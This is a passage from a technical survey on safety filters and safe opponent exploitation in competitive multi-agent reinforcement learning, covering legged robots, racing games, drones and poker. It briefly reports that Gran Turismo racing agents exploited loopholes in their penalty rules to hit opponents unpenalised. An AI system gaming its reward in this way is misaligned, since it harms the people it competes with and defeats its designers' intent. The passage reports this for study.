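During training, Adalat and colleagues choose the contract that earns the team the most. Competitors would disagree about which contract to choose. At the merge, a driver who promises to yield gets the lower payoff and would gain by breaking the promise. If that happened, the other driver's shield would permit an action that causes a collision.

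### Calculating the correction directly

Barrier-function filters slow training because they solve an optimisation problem at every step. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* replaces the optimisation with a formula. Each constraint $h \le 0$ becomes an equation $h + \mu = 0$, where $\mu \ge 0$ is the unused margin. The solutions form a surface called the constraint manifold. The controller cancels any motion that would carry the agent off this surface and keeps the part of the proposed action that runs along it. On the same graphics card, 200,000 rounds of training would take an estimated 9 hours with the formula and 137 hours with a barrier-function filter.

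The paper's safety proof requires every agent to start in a safe state and use this controller. It also requires that an agent never have more constraints at their limit than it has independent ways to move, which is two for a robot moving in a plane. The theorem does not cover the middle car in the three-car example, because that car has two constraints at their limit but only one way to move, which is to speed up or slow down.

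In six simulated tasks, 98.6% to 99.9% of agents stayed safe throughout a run, and 65% to 99% also reached their goals. Most of the safety came from the controller, which still kept more than 96% of agents safe without the learned planner that sets short-term targets. In one task, however, removing the planner reduced the share of agents that also reached their goals from 87% to 49%. The paper attributes the remaining violations to the finite length of time steps, too many constraints at once, errors in estimating what the neighbours are doing, and each agent considering only its three nearest neighbours and obstacles.

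The braking distance in this method assumes that both agents will brake. For a closing speed $v$, the controller keeps a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ plus a fixed allowance, where $a$ is twice the maximum deceleration of one agent. If two robots approach head-on at 2 m/s each and can each brake at 1 m/s², this distance is 4 m before the allowance. If one of them keeps coming at 2 m/s, the other needs 8 m and has to finish by reversing at 2 m/s.

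Choi and colleagues also provide a worst-case version of the filter for use against rivals. It assumes that the other agent will do whatever is most dangerous, so it doesn't depend on that agent's promises or on knowing its plans. But it requires larger distances between agents and, like the other version, handles only one opponent at a time.

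## Training competitors inside a safety filter

Recent work suggests that training an agent with its safety filter already in place avoids much of the performance loss that many researchers expect from a filter. In the braking example, the follower needed a gap of 15 m to stay safe whatever its leader did. In a race, a rival who settles for 10 m would seem to have the advantage. Many researchers also expect a filter to disrupt learning, because a policy that takes no account of the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter overrides.

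### What a perfect filter costs a single agent

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a perfect filter costs a single agent nothing beyond the cost of the safety requirement itself. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of actions that are certain to keep the agent in its safe set, and let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the filter carries out when the policy proposes $a$. In these symbols, a filter is perfect if, in every state of the safe set,

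$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The method treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent may propose any action, and the environment responds to the filtered version. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the agent, which stays in its safe set even during training.

The proof starts from the fact that filtering makes any policy safe, so the filtered agent can't outperform the best safe policy. Filtering also leaves safe policies unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available to the agent. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered environment is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

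The result compares the agent only with other safe policies. At the merge, a perfect filter would make driver 1 yield every time. If driver 2 goes half the time, driver 1 earns 2, the most it can earn without risking a collision. With a budget of 0.2 collisions per merge, it could earn 2.4.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside four walls. One filter simulated each proposed action and checked that the car could still stop safely after it. This filter allowed no violations in five training runs of each task, and the car earned at least as much reward as under standard methods. A second filter, which relied only on a learned safety value, allowed some violations, but fewer than the methods without a filter. The first filter's result depended on a stationary car being safe in these tasks, which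 may not be true with a rival on the track.

If the opponent's policy is fixed, the opponent is part of the environment and the theorem still applies. But when both sides learn, each side's best policy changes with the other's policy, so there is no single best return for a filter to preserve. A result for competitors therefore has to be about equilibria.

### A game in which the player at fault loses

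Wu and colleagues provide such a result for two-player games that end at the first safety violation. If only one player violates its safety constraints, that player loses. If both do so at once, as in a collision, a fault rule decides who loses. In their touchdown game between four-legged robots, described earlier, the robot that was closing in faster is at fault. If one robot walks forward at 1 m/s and the other at 0.9 m/s when they collide, the first loses.

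Counting a violation as a loss puts safety and performance on a single scale. Exactly one player is at fault for each violation, so the game is zero-sum. It therefore has a value, and every policy has a well-defined exploitability. If both players lost after a collision, an equilibrium policy would no longer guarantee a payoff.

In the filtered game, each player has a perfect filter that keeps it safe whatever the other does. By the theorem, if both players run their policies from a Nash equilibrium of this game through their filters, the filtered policies form a Nash equilibrium of the original game with both players restricted to safe policies.

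The proof is short. Write $\phi\pi$ for a policy $\pi$ run through its player's filter, $J$ for player 1's expected payoff and $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ for the equilibrium of the filtered game. Suppose player 1 switches to another safe policy $\mu$. The filter leaves safe actions alone, so $\phi\mu = \mu$ and

$$J(\mu,\ \phi\pi_2^*) = J(\phi\mu,\ \phi\pi_2^*) \le J(\phi\pi_1^*,\ \phi\pi_2^*).$$

The inequality holds because player 1 could also have chosen $\mu$ in the filtered game, where it cannot gain by changing its strategy. The same argument applies to player 2. Designers can therefore focus training on winning and rely on the filter for safety, without making either player exploitable by a safe opponent.

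### When the opponent is not safe

The restriction to safe opponents matters a lot. Suppose an attacker can play normally or sprint along the edge of the field. The sprint usually succeeds if the defender stays in the centre, but if the defender has moved across, the attacker runs off the field while turning. The table gives the defender's net win rate, which is the share of games it wins minus the share it loses.

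| | Attacker plays normally | Attacker sprints along the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards the centre | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Defender covers the edge | 0 | 1 |

The sprint could end off the field, so a perfect filter rules it out. The defender's best policy against a filtered attacker is always to guard the centre, and no safe attacker can exploit it. But a reckless attacker can sprint every time and push the defender's net win rate down to −0.6. If the defender instead guarded the centre only five times in nine, it would guarantee a net win rate of at least 0.11 against both kinds of attacker. Always guarding the centre therefore has an exploitability of 0.71 in the unrestricted game. A reckless attacker is penalised only if it commits a violation, and it wins if its gamble succeeds.

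The fault rule has no effect on the equilibrium in the theorem, because two players with perfect filters never commit a violation. It matters when a filter is imperfect or an opponent is reckless. In the touchdown game, the margin for contact is the distance between the robots, so each filter guards against every collision, including those the rules would blame on the opponent. A robot that stands still can't be the one closing in faster, so it would win if the opponent ran into it, but its filter may still make it step aside and give up ground.

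The theorem also assumes that the players have found an equilibrium, but their learning algorithm may not find one. Real filters only approximate a perfect one, and Wu and colleagues do not establish how much exploitability the filters' errors can add.

### The touchdown experiments

The Safety to Competence method has two stages. The first trains the filter against an adversary, without regard to touchdowns. The second trains two robots to play against each other with their filters on, and the same filters stay on after training. The policies receive no description of the filter and no penalty when it intervenes. In 35% of the parallel simulations, a robot may face an earlier version of a policy instead of its current opponent. The training favours earlier versions that win about half their games, so that the robots practise in balanced matches and don't specialise against one opponent.

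Wu and colleagues compared the method with four others: early termination, which ends a training episode at the first violation; a fixed penalty, which subtracts a set amount of reward for each violation; *Constrained Policy Optimization*; and an adjustable Lagrange multiplier. All the methods used the same learning algorithm and network design for the game itself, with five training runs each. They also tested each of the four alternatives with the Safety to Competence filter added only after training.

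In the symmetric game, where both robots try to score, robots trained by Safety to Competence won 76.5% of their games, and 90.0% of their games were free of violations. The table gives the results for the other methods. Each row comes from 31,200 games per version.

| Training method | Wins, no filter | Violation-free, no filter | Wins, filter added later | Violation-free, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
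| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| *Constrained Policy Optimization* | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter later raised the share of violation-free games by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. A violation can lose the game, but fewer violations can't explain most of Safety to Competence's advantage over the fixed-penalty and Lagrange robots. With the late filter, those robots were about as safe as Safety to Competence but still won 23 and 32 percentage points fewer games, respectively.

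Wu and colleagues attribute it to training with the filter. A policy trained without one keeps proposing actions that the filter has to override, so it plays worse. In the braking example, a driver used to following closely would have to brake repeatedly, while one who had trained with the filter could learn to keep a longer distance and a steady speed. The team also saw feints and sudden stop-and-turn moves emerge earlier when the robots trained with the filter, probably because they spent less time falling over and leaving the field.

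In a second version of the game, one robot attacks and the other defends. Adding a filter after training often made results worse in this version. The win rate for early termination fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, with no improvement in safety, and the win rate for the Lagrange multiplier fell from 63.0% to 49.5%. Robots trained with the filter won 77.5% of their games and played 87.9% without violations.

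For the symmetric game, the team estimated each policy's exploitability by finding its most successful opponent among the nine versions. The strongest opponent against Safety to Competence had an average net win rate of 0.11, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for the strongest opponents against the other methods. Without draws, a net rate of 0.11 means winning about 56 games out of 100, and 0.75 means about 88. Some of these opponents had no filter, so the result is also some evidence that Safety to Competence is hard to exploit through reckless play.

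The true exploitability could be much higher, however, because nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat these robots. In Timbers and colleagues' poker test, the best possible opponents won more than three times as much as an ordinary strong one. In the comparison with policies trained without a filter, Safety to Competence also had an extra stage of training, for the filter.

### Ten rounds against a person

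The team then ran the policies on a real robot, which played the attack-and-defence game against a person. Trackers on both players supplied their positions. The robot played ten rounds in each role with each method, and the table gives the number of successes.

| Method | Attacking: scored | Attacking: no violation | Defending: prevented a score until time ran out | Defending: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
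| Safety to Competence | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| *Constrained Policy Optimization* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Ten rounds are enough to distinguish a good policy from a very bad one, but too few to detect a small difference. With seven successes in ten rounds, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 35% to 93%. If Safety to Competence and early termination were equally good attackers, a gap of at least two successes would occur about half the time. A gap of seven, as with *Constrained Policy Optimization*, would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand.

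The defending robot trained with *Constrained Policy Optimization* committed no violations because it crossed the field passively and never challenged the person. A safety rate is therefore informative only alongside a measure of performance.

The person also ran faster against Safety to Competence, reaching an average peak speed of 2.14 m/s when the robot attacked and 2.40 m/s when it defended. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the robot coped with tougher opposition. The higher speeds may partly reflect longer rounds, since an early violation ends a round before the person has had to run hard.

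### Rules of contact in motor racing

In the touchdown game, comparing speeds determines who is at fault. In motor racing, human stewards decide case by case, and their rules leave much to judgement. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, when they trained Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent for a realistic PlayStation racing game. The agent earned rewards for progress and overtaking. It could detect contact with another car but not who was to blame, and it had no safety filter.

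*Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (Sony AI, 2022) describes attempts to define fault in collisions. The team first penalised every collision, which made the agent too cautious. A version with very large penalties pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. The team next tried to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. Every rule had loopholes, and the agents learned to hit opponents without being penalised. About a week before the first public event, expert players warned that such driving would get the agents thrown out.

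The final version added three penalties together. A small one applied to any contact, whoever was at fault, which closed the loopholes. Another applied when the agent hit a car from behind. It grew with the square of the difference in speed, so the penalty at a difference of 10 m/s was 25 times the penalty at 2 m/s. On the fastest track, a third penalty applied to collisions that the agent had probably caused.

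The choice of training opponents mattered as much as the penalties. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while those trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and stopped being competitive. Racing against copies of itself didn't prepare the agent for people. A person may brake a fraction of a second earlier than a copy would, and if the agent hits their car from behind, stewards blame the agent. The final training therefore used a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents.

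Four copies of the agent lost to four of the world's best players 86 to 70 in July 2021, then won the October rematch 104 to 52. The agents had learned to win but still broke the rules. In the last race of the rematch, they received two penalties for excessive contact, and the human team received one.

Sophy received the exact positions of nearby cars from the game. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for the next game in the series that drives without this advantage, using its own camera view and on-board sensors. It consistently beats the built-in drivers.

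### Safety filters for racing drivers

Researchers have also built safety filters for racing cars. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) presented one that doesn't depend on the task being learned, so the same filter can protect different policies. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) presented one that assists human drivers in a racing simulator. Its safety margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller. Like the touchdown filter, it looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one, in this case the driver's.

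In a study, 83 people drove either without help, with this gradual filter, or with a simpler one that took over only at the last moment. The gradual filter improved safety and satisfaction over driving without help, and it did not reduce drivers' sense of control. It was at least as safe as the last-moment filter and gave drivers a greater sense of control, more comfort and more satisfaction.

The study's main measures did not include lap times or finishing positions, so it provides little evidence about competitive strength. The filter offers less protection against a hostile rival than the touchdown filter does. Its safety value treats other cars as part of the environment, not as opponents trying to cause a crash. The drivers in the study also met only one other car, which was less powerful than theirs.

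### Drone racing without a filter

Recent work on drone racing has relied on rewards and varied opponents instead of filters. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drones mainly to beat each other. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind and 50 for finishing a lap first. The penalty was 2 points for a final crash and only 0.1 for other contact.

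With these rewards, the drones learned to overtake and block. In one real race, the leading drone swung wide at a gate and forced its rival into the frame. The rewards did not penalize harm to the rival. The drones also took more risks under pressure. In one comparison, a drone reached 9.9 m/s against an active rival but only 8.7 m/s after the rival had crashed.

In simulation, the competitive policy won an average of 91% of its races against three other kinds of policy. But its real races against one weak opponent, whose behaviour it had not encountered in training, all ended in draws. The policy crashed twice while clearly ahead and once at the start. A weak rival can therefore be more dangerous than a strong one if its behaviour is unfamiliar.

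*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) addressed this weakness with a league of varied opponents. Three quarters of the time, an agent raced against earlier versions of itself. Otherwise, its opponents came from a fixed group of 20 policies, including four that flew as fast as possible and ignored the other drones. A penalty discouraged agents from flying within 20 cm of each other. At 22 m/s, an agent earned about 0.44 per step for progress, and the penalty per step was about 1.2 at the point of contact but only 0.04 at 15 cm. A larger speed-dependent penalty made the drones safer but slower.

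The team compared training methods in 64,000 simulated races between four drones. League-trained drones averaged 4.96 seconds a lap, compared with 4.93 seconds for drones trained alone, and completed more of their races than drones trained by any other method. In separate races with one to eight identical copies of a policy, league training cut the average crash rate from 78% to 23%. Even so, with eight drones, the league-trained policy completed only 56% of the race distance on average.

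Testing drones only against the partners they trained with can be misleading. Drones trained together without a league avoided their training partners almost perfectly, because each had settled on its own line through the course. When copies of the same policy raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the distance.

The team also raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. Both he and the learned policy completed every solo run. In five one-against-one races, the policy always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. He usually fell behind and then took greater risks to catch up. Five races are a small sample. The comparison also exaggerates any difference in judgement, because the policy received every drone's exact position from a motion-capture system while Schaepper flew from a camera view.

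Caution still reduced the drones' chances of winning the simulated races. Those trained alone crashed most often but also took the largest share of first places. In a four-drone race where only first place counts, a crash is no worse than finishing second, unlike a violation in the touchdown game, which turns a possible win into a loss. Geles and colleagues therefore accept that the reckless policy may be the better choice in such a race.

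## Guaranteeing a payoff while exploiting weak opponents

A poker or trading program carries its losses from one round to the next, unlike a drone in a race where only first place counts, so its owner may want a minimum payoff that is guaranteed whatever the other agents do. This guarantee doesn't limit the harm the program can do to others.

### What a guarantee costs against sensible rivals

An equilibrium strategy can do badly if the other players are faulty or irrational. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2002) therefore studies the safety-level strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff, and compares that payoff with what the agent would earn in equilibrium.

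In his first example, two players each send a message over one of two lines. The fast line is worth $X$ to a player who has it alone, and the slow line is worth $\alpha X$, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1. If both choose the same line, each gets half that line's value. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival takes the fast line | Rival takes the slow line |
|---|---|---|
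| Player takes the fast line | $0.5X$ | $X$ |
| Player takes the slow line | $0.8X$ | $0.4X$ |

In the mixed equilibrium, each player takes the fast line with probability $(2-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$, which is 2/3 here, and earns two thirds of $X$. The safety-level strategy takes the fast line with probability $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 4/9, and also earns two thirds of $X$, whichever line the rival takes. For any $\alpha$ in this range, both payoffs equal $1.5\alpha X/(1+\alpha)$.

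Only the safety-level strategy guarantees this amount. A player who uses the randomized equilibrium strategy earns $0.6X$ if the rival always takes the fast line. The game also has two equilibria without randomness, where one player takes the fast line for $X$ and the other takes the slow line for $0.8X$. The guarantee therefore matches the worst of the three equilibria, and players who can coordinate do better.

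Tennenholtz proved a general version for games with two players and two actions each, provided that no action dominates another and no payoffs tie. If the safety-level strategy randomises, it guarantees as much as the player earns in an equilibrium. In the equilibrium, the rival randomises so that both of the player's actions pay the same. Under the safety-level strategy, the player randomises so that both of the rival's actions leave it with the same payoff. With payoffs $a, b$ in the first row and $c, d$ in the second, both calculations give

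$$\frac{ad-bc}{a-b-c+d}.$$

The result can fail when the safety-level strategy does not randomise. Each cell in the next game lists the player's payoff and then the rival's.

| | Rival chooses 1 | Rival chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses 1 | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| Player chooses 2 | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

The player can guarantee 50 by always choosing action 2. In the only equilibrium, the player chooses each action half the time, the rival chooses action 1 a fifth of the time, and the player earns 52. Always choosing action 2 also earns 52 against the rival's equilibrium strategy, so the player loses nothing there by taking the guarantee. If the rival knew that the player always chose action 2, it would choose action 1 to earn 200 instead of 90, and the player would get 60. The player's payoff falls to 50 only if the rival always chooses action 2, and the rival then gives up 110. The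 equilibrium strategy earns only 45 against a rival who always chooses action 2.

With many players on the two lines, each line's value is split equally among its users. The same randomised strategy then guarantees at least 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff as the number of players grows. The player earns least when the others split evenly between the lines, getting $4\alpha/(1+\alpha)^2$ of the equilibrium payoff, which is 8/9 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and almost 99% at $\alpha = 0.8$. If the slow line can have any speed, a suitable strategy still guarantees three quarters of the equilibrium payoff.

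The guarantee is weaker in auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays its own bid, Tennenholtz's strategy secures at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of the equilibrium payoff. This assumes that rivals' valuations are spread evenly over a known range and that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them. A rival willing to overpay could reduce the strategy's payoff to zero.

### The price of safety against a weak opponent

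In a zero-sum game, a safety-level strategy is also an equilibrium strategy, and it guarantees the value of the game. An agent that plays it gives up no payoff against a perfect opponent, but may earn no more against a weak one.

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, an agent that plays all three equally often averages zero. An agent that always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and averages 0.25. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, that agent loses 1 every round.

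A cautious agent can play paper with weight $w$ and play uniformly otherwise. It then gains $0.25w$ a round on average and has an exploitability of $w$. If it is willing to risk an expected loss of 0.1 a round, it can set $w = 0.1$ and expect to gain 0.025 a round.

The agent can gain twice as much from the same budget by choosing its whole strategy more carefully. Scissors is its worst action against this opponent, so it can take all the extra weight for paper from scissors. If it plays rock 33.3% of the time, paper 43.3% and scissors 23.3%, it gains 0.05 a round and still can't lose more than 0.1 on average.

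| Risk budget per round | Gain from mixing paper with uniform play | Gain from the best strategy within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An agent that takes a third of the maximum risk gets two thirds of the maximum gain. These figures assume that the agent is right about the opponent's habits.

### Restricted Nash responses

Finding the best strategy within a risk budget is easy in rock-paper-scissors but was impractical even for moderately sized games. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, replaced the direct search with an ordinary equilibrium problem. They start from a model of the opponent and change the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise play freely. The agent's equilibrium strategy in the changed game, called a restricted Nash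 response, is an equilibrium strategy of the original game at $p = 0$ and a best response to the model at $p = 1$.

Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the response's exploitability and $v^*$ the value of the original game. The free part of the opponent's play does as much damage as possible, so the agent earns

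$$p \times (\text{payoff against the model}) + (1-p)(v^* - \varepsilon).$$

Any other strategy with exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$ earns at least $v^* - \varepsilon$ against the free part. If it earned more against the model than the agent's strategy does, it would earn more overall, so the agent's strategy would not be a best response in the changed game.

A small change in $p$ can change the response abruptly. In the rock-paper-scissors example, if $p$ is below 2/3, the opponent can use its free rounds to cancel its bias towards rock, so the response is uniform play. Between 2/3 and 8/9, the response is to play rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, with an exploitability of 0.33. Above 8/9, the response is always paper. The strategy for a budget of 0.1 ties with others at exactly $p = 2/3$, so a solver would miss it. The agent can still reach it by using the rock-and-paper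 mix in 30% of rounds and uniform play in the rest.

The poker experiments used two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ game states. Johanson and colleagues grouped similar hands to reduce this to about 6.5 billion states, and computed responses to seven poker programs. The table covers three of them. Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. Each average is over all seven programs and a near-equilibrium player.

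| Target program | Best response: against target | Best response: average | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: average | Near-equilibrium player: against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |

The best responses won heavily against their targets but lost on average, even with those wins included. Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ to keep the restricted responses' exploitability close to 100 in the simplified game. These responses gave up much of the gain against the weakest targets but were far less fragile. But the near-equilibrium player averaged 56, and only four of the seven restricted responses averaged more. A restricted response is therefore most useful when the agent has some evidence about which opponent it faces.

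The team then let a program choose among four responses according to how well each was doing. Against two programs that had not been used to build the responses, the version with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium player, while the version with ordinary best responses did poorly.

### Gifts

An agent that plays a restricted response risks earning less than the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed when an agent can exploit an opponent without that risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

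The solution depends on gifts, which an opponent gives when its strategy is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent. By playing that equilibrium strategy, the agent earns more than the value of the game at no risk. It can later risk this surplus to try to exploit the opponent.

There are no gifts in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, because every opponent strategy is a best response to the only equilibrium strategy, uniform play, which averages zero whatever the opponent does. The agent must depart from uniform play to earn anything, and the first time it does, it has no surplus to cover the loss if the opponent chooses the right reply.

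Now suppose a player can also forfeit a round by failing to show a hand, which loses 1 to any hand the other player shows. Uniform play earns 1 whenever the opponent forfeits, so a forfeit is a gift. The agent can keep an account that starts at $k_1 = 0$ and changes after each round by

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + V_1(x_t, b_t) - v^*,$$

where $x_t$ is the agent's strategy, $b_t$ is the opponent's action and $v^*$ is zero here. The agent may use a strategy only if its exploitability is no higher than the current balance.

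While the agent plays uniformly, a win with rock against scissors adds nothing to its balance, because $V_1(x_t,b_t)$ averages over the agent's own random choice. The opponent's first forfeit adds 1, which is enough for the agent to play paper for a round. If the opponent plays scissors, the balance returns to zero and the agent goes back to uniform play. If the opponent plays rock, the balance rises to 2. The balance never becomes negative, so the agent's total expected payoff never falls below the value of the game.

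If the opponent forfeits 10% of rounds and plays the rest as before, favouring rock, uniform play earns 0.1 a round and paper earns 0.325. The balance therefore tends to grow, and the agent can eventually play paper almost all the time.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms are harder to apply to poker because they need an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for the largest versions of the game. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent starts from. If that worst case is 0.05 a hand below the game's value, the agent is guaranteed only that lower payoff, and any opponent play that does less damage than the worst case adds to the amount the agent can risk. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) also redefines safety for large games in which the starting strategy is exploitable. Both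 approaches stop adaptation from making the agent's position worse, but neither fixes the starting strategy's weaknesses.

Another difficulty is that Jeary and Turrini's algorithm assumes the agent sees the opponent's cards at the end of every hand, but real players often fold without showing them. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) lets an agent try strategies that reveal more about the opponent, but only if their worst-case payoff is no more than a fixed amount below what the starting strategy guarantees.

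The method in *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does not need gifts because it accepts a small total loss. The agent mostly plays its equilibrium strategy and gives a small weight to a learning algorithm. Whenever the equilibrium strategy appears to do much worse than some alternative, the agent doubles that weight and restarts the learning algorithm. The expected loss stays below a constant however long the match lasts, while the gain against a fixed weak opponent eventually grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The agent needs to see only the results of its own actions. The full guarantee requires an equilibrium strategy that uses every action, as in rock-paper-scissors.

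The agent can take a long time to start exploiting a weak opponent. In a match of 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the formulas limit the total expected loss to 2 but give the learner a starting weight of only about 0.2%. Against the opponent who favours rock, that weight would first double after about 7,000 rounds. The agent would gain less than 10 over the entire match, while always playing paper would gain 2,500.

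### Checking the finished strategy

Some methods rely on a model of the opponent for their safety. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, for example, builds a set of strategies that probably contains the opponent's real one, so its payoff guarantee also holds only with high probability. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, use a model to propose a strategy but not to judge whether that strategy is safe. Their method, CS-RNR, starts from an equilibrium strategy and reconsiders it at set points in the match:

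1. The agent groups similar situations and counts how often the opponent takes each action. It puts a confidence sequence around each frequency, an interval that remains statistically valid however often the agent checks it. The agent flags an action when the whole interval is more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
2. It builds a cautious model that includes only the smallest deviation consistent with the data. If an equilibrium player would fold 30% of the time and the opponent's interval runs from 45% to 65%, the model folds 45% of the time.
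3. It computes a restricted response to this model. In this version, the chance of having to follow the model applies separately at each decision, instead of once for the whole hand.
4. It computes the exploitability of the complete strategy by finding the opponent's best reply in the original game.
5. It plays the strategy only if its exploitability is within the budget. Otherwise, it tries a lower $p$ or returns to the equilibrium strategy.

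Because step 4 doesn't use the model, a wrong model can reduce the agent's gains but can't lower its guarantee. The guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the agent's strategy and adapts to it. But it limits only the expected loss per hand, so the total can still be large. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, an agent could lose an average of 120 chips over 800 hands, and more with bad luck.

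Li and Huang tested the method on Leduc hold'em, the miniature poker game described earlier, against 24 scripted opponents. Half made one or two glaring mistakes, and the others deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations. The table gives the average gain, in chips per hand above the equilibrium value, over the last 160 of 800 hands.

| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
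|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | Not certified |
| Fixed mixture | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with $p = 0.5$ | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR, budget 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The all-or-nothing rule plays the equilibrium strategy except for occasional tests, and switches to a full best response once its winnings confirm that the opponent has a weakness. CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as this rule, which also lost money to three opponents because it kept spending money on inconclusive tests.

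The fixed mixture plays a best response to the same cautious model on half the hands and the equilibrium strategy on the rest. It gained slightly more than CS-RNR but exceeded the budget 13.6 times over. A best response to a nearly perfect player can be extremely exploitable because it may be based entirely on tiny differences in payoff. Playing it half the time only halves that exploitability. As in rock-paper-scissors, the agent does better if it chooses the whole strategy with the worst case in mind.

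A restricted response with a constant $p$ of 0.5 did almost as well as CS-RNR and also stayed within the budget. Most of the gain therefore came from the restricted response, not from adjusting $p$ during play. But nothing guaranteed in advance that a $p$ of 0.5 would stay within the budget. In a test with six of the opponents, a constant $p$ of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248.

The final check matters most against deceptive opponents. In the stress tests, one opponent displayed a weakness until the agent changed its strategy to exploit it, then switched to the best reply. Against this opponent, CS-RNR lost 0.009 chips a hand, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25. Against an opponent who always played the best reply, CS-RNR's worst expected loss on any hand was 0.063, equal to the limit in its certificate. Over 36,000 hands across three games, no expected loss exceeded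 its certificate by more than the numerical tolerance. Since the guarantee is a theorem, these tests mainly show that the software implements it correctly.

### Slow evidence and large games

CS-RNR captured only 18% of the gain available with perfect knowledge. It exploited only 13 of the 24 opponents, partly because small deviations take a long time to confirm. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the agent needs roughly 1,000 observations of that situation to be sure. In 800 hands, it sees each group of situations only 40 to 155 times. In a separate test on the 12 opponents with small, widespread deviations, CS-RNR acted against one of them within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

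Large mistakes can also go unnoticed if they occur in rare situations. In a version of Leduc with more cards, three opponents made mistakes worth about 1.3 chips a hand to a player who knew about them. CS-RNR gained nothing from any of the three in 800 hands, because those situations came up too rarely.

Step 4 restricts the method to small games because the program must go through the entire game tree to find the opponent's best reply. Leduc has only 288 distinct decision situations, and the check takes three milliseconds. According to Jeary and Turrini, two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, far too many for any computer to visit.

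Exploitability computed in a simplified game may be too low, because an opponent in the real game can use distinctions that the simplification removed. Training an opponent to beat the agent is also insufficient, because it gives only a lower bound on the agent's worst-case loss, and a certificate needs an upper bound. Li and Huang propose looking for approximations that never underestimate exploitability, but leave this for future work.

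### Regularised opponent models

In continuous games with no game tree to search, an agent can try to limit its exploitability through training. In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) keep the agent's model of a new opponent close to a varied group of strong players. They create this group before the agent meets the opponent by training five policies for each side against one another. They use the group in place of an equilibrium, which would be too hard to compute.

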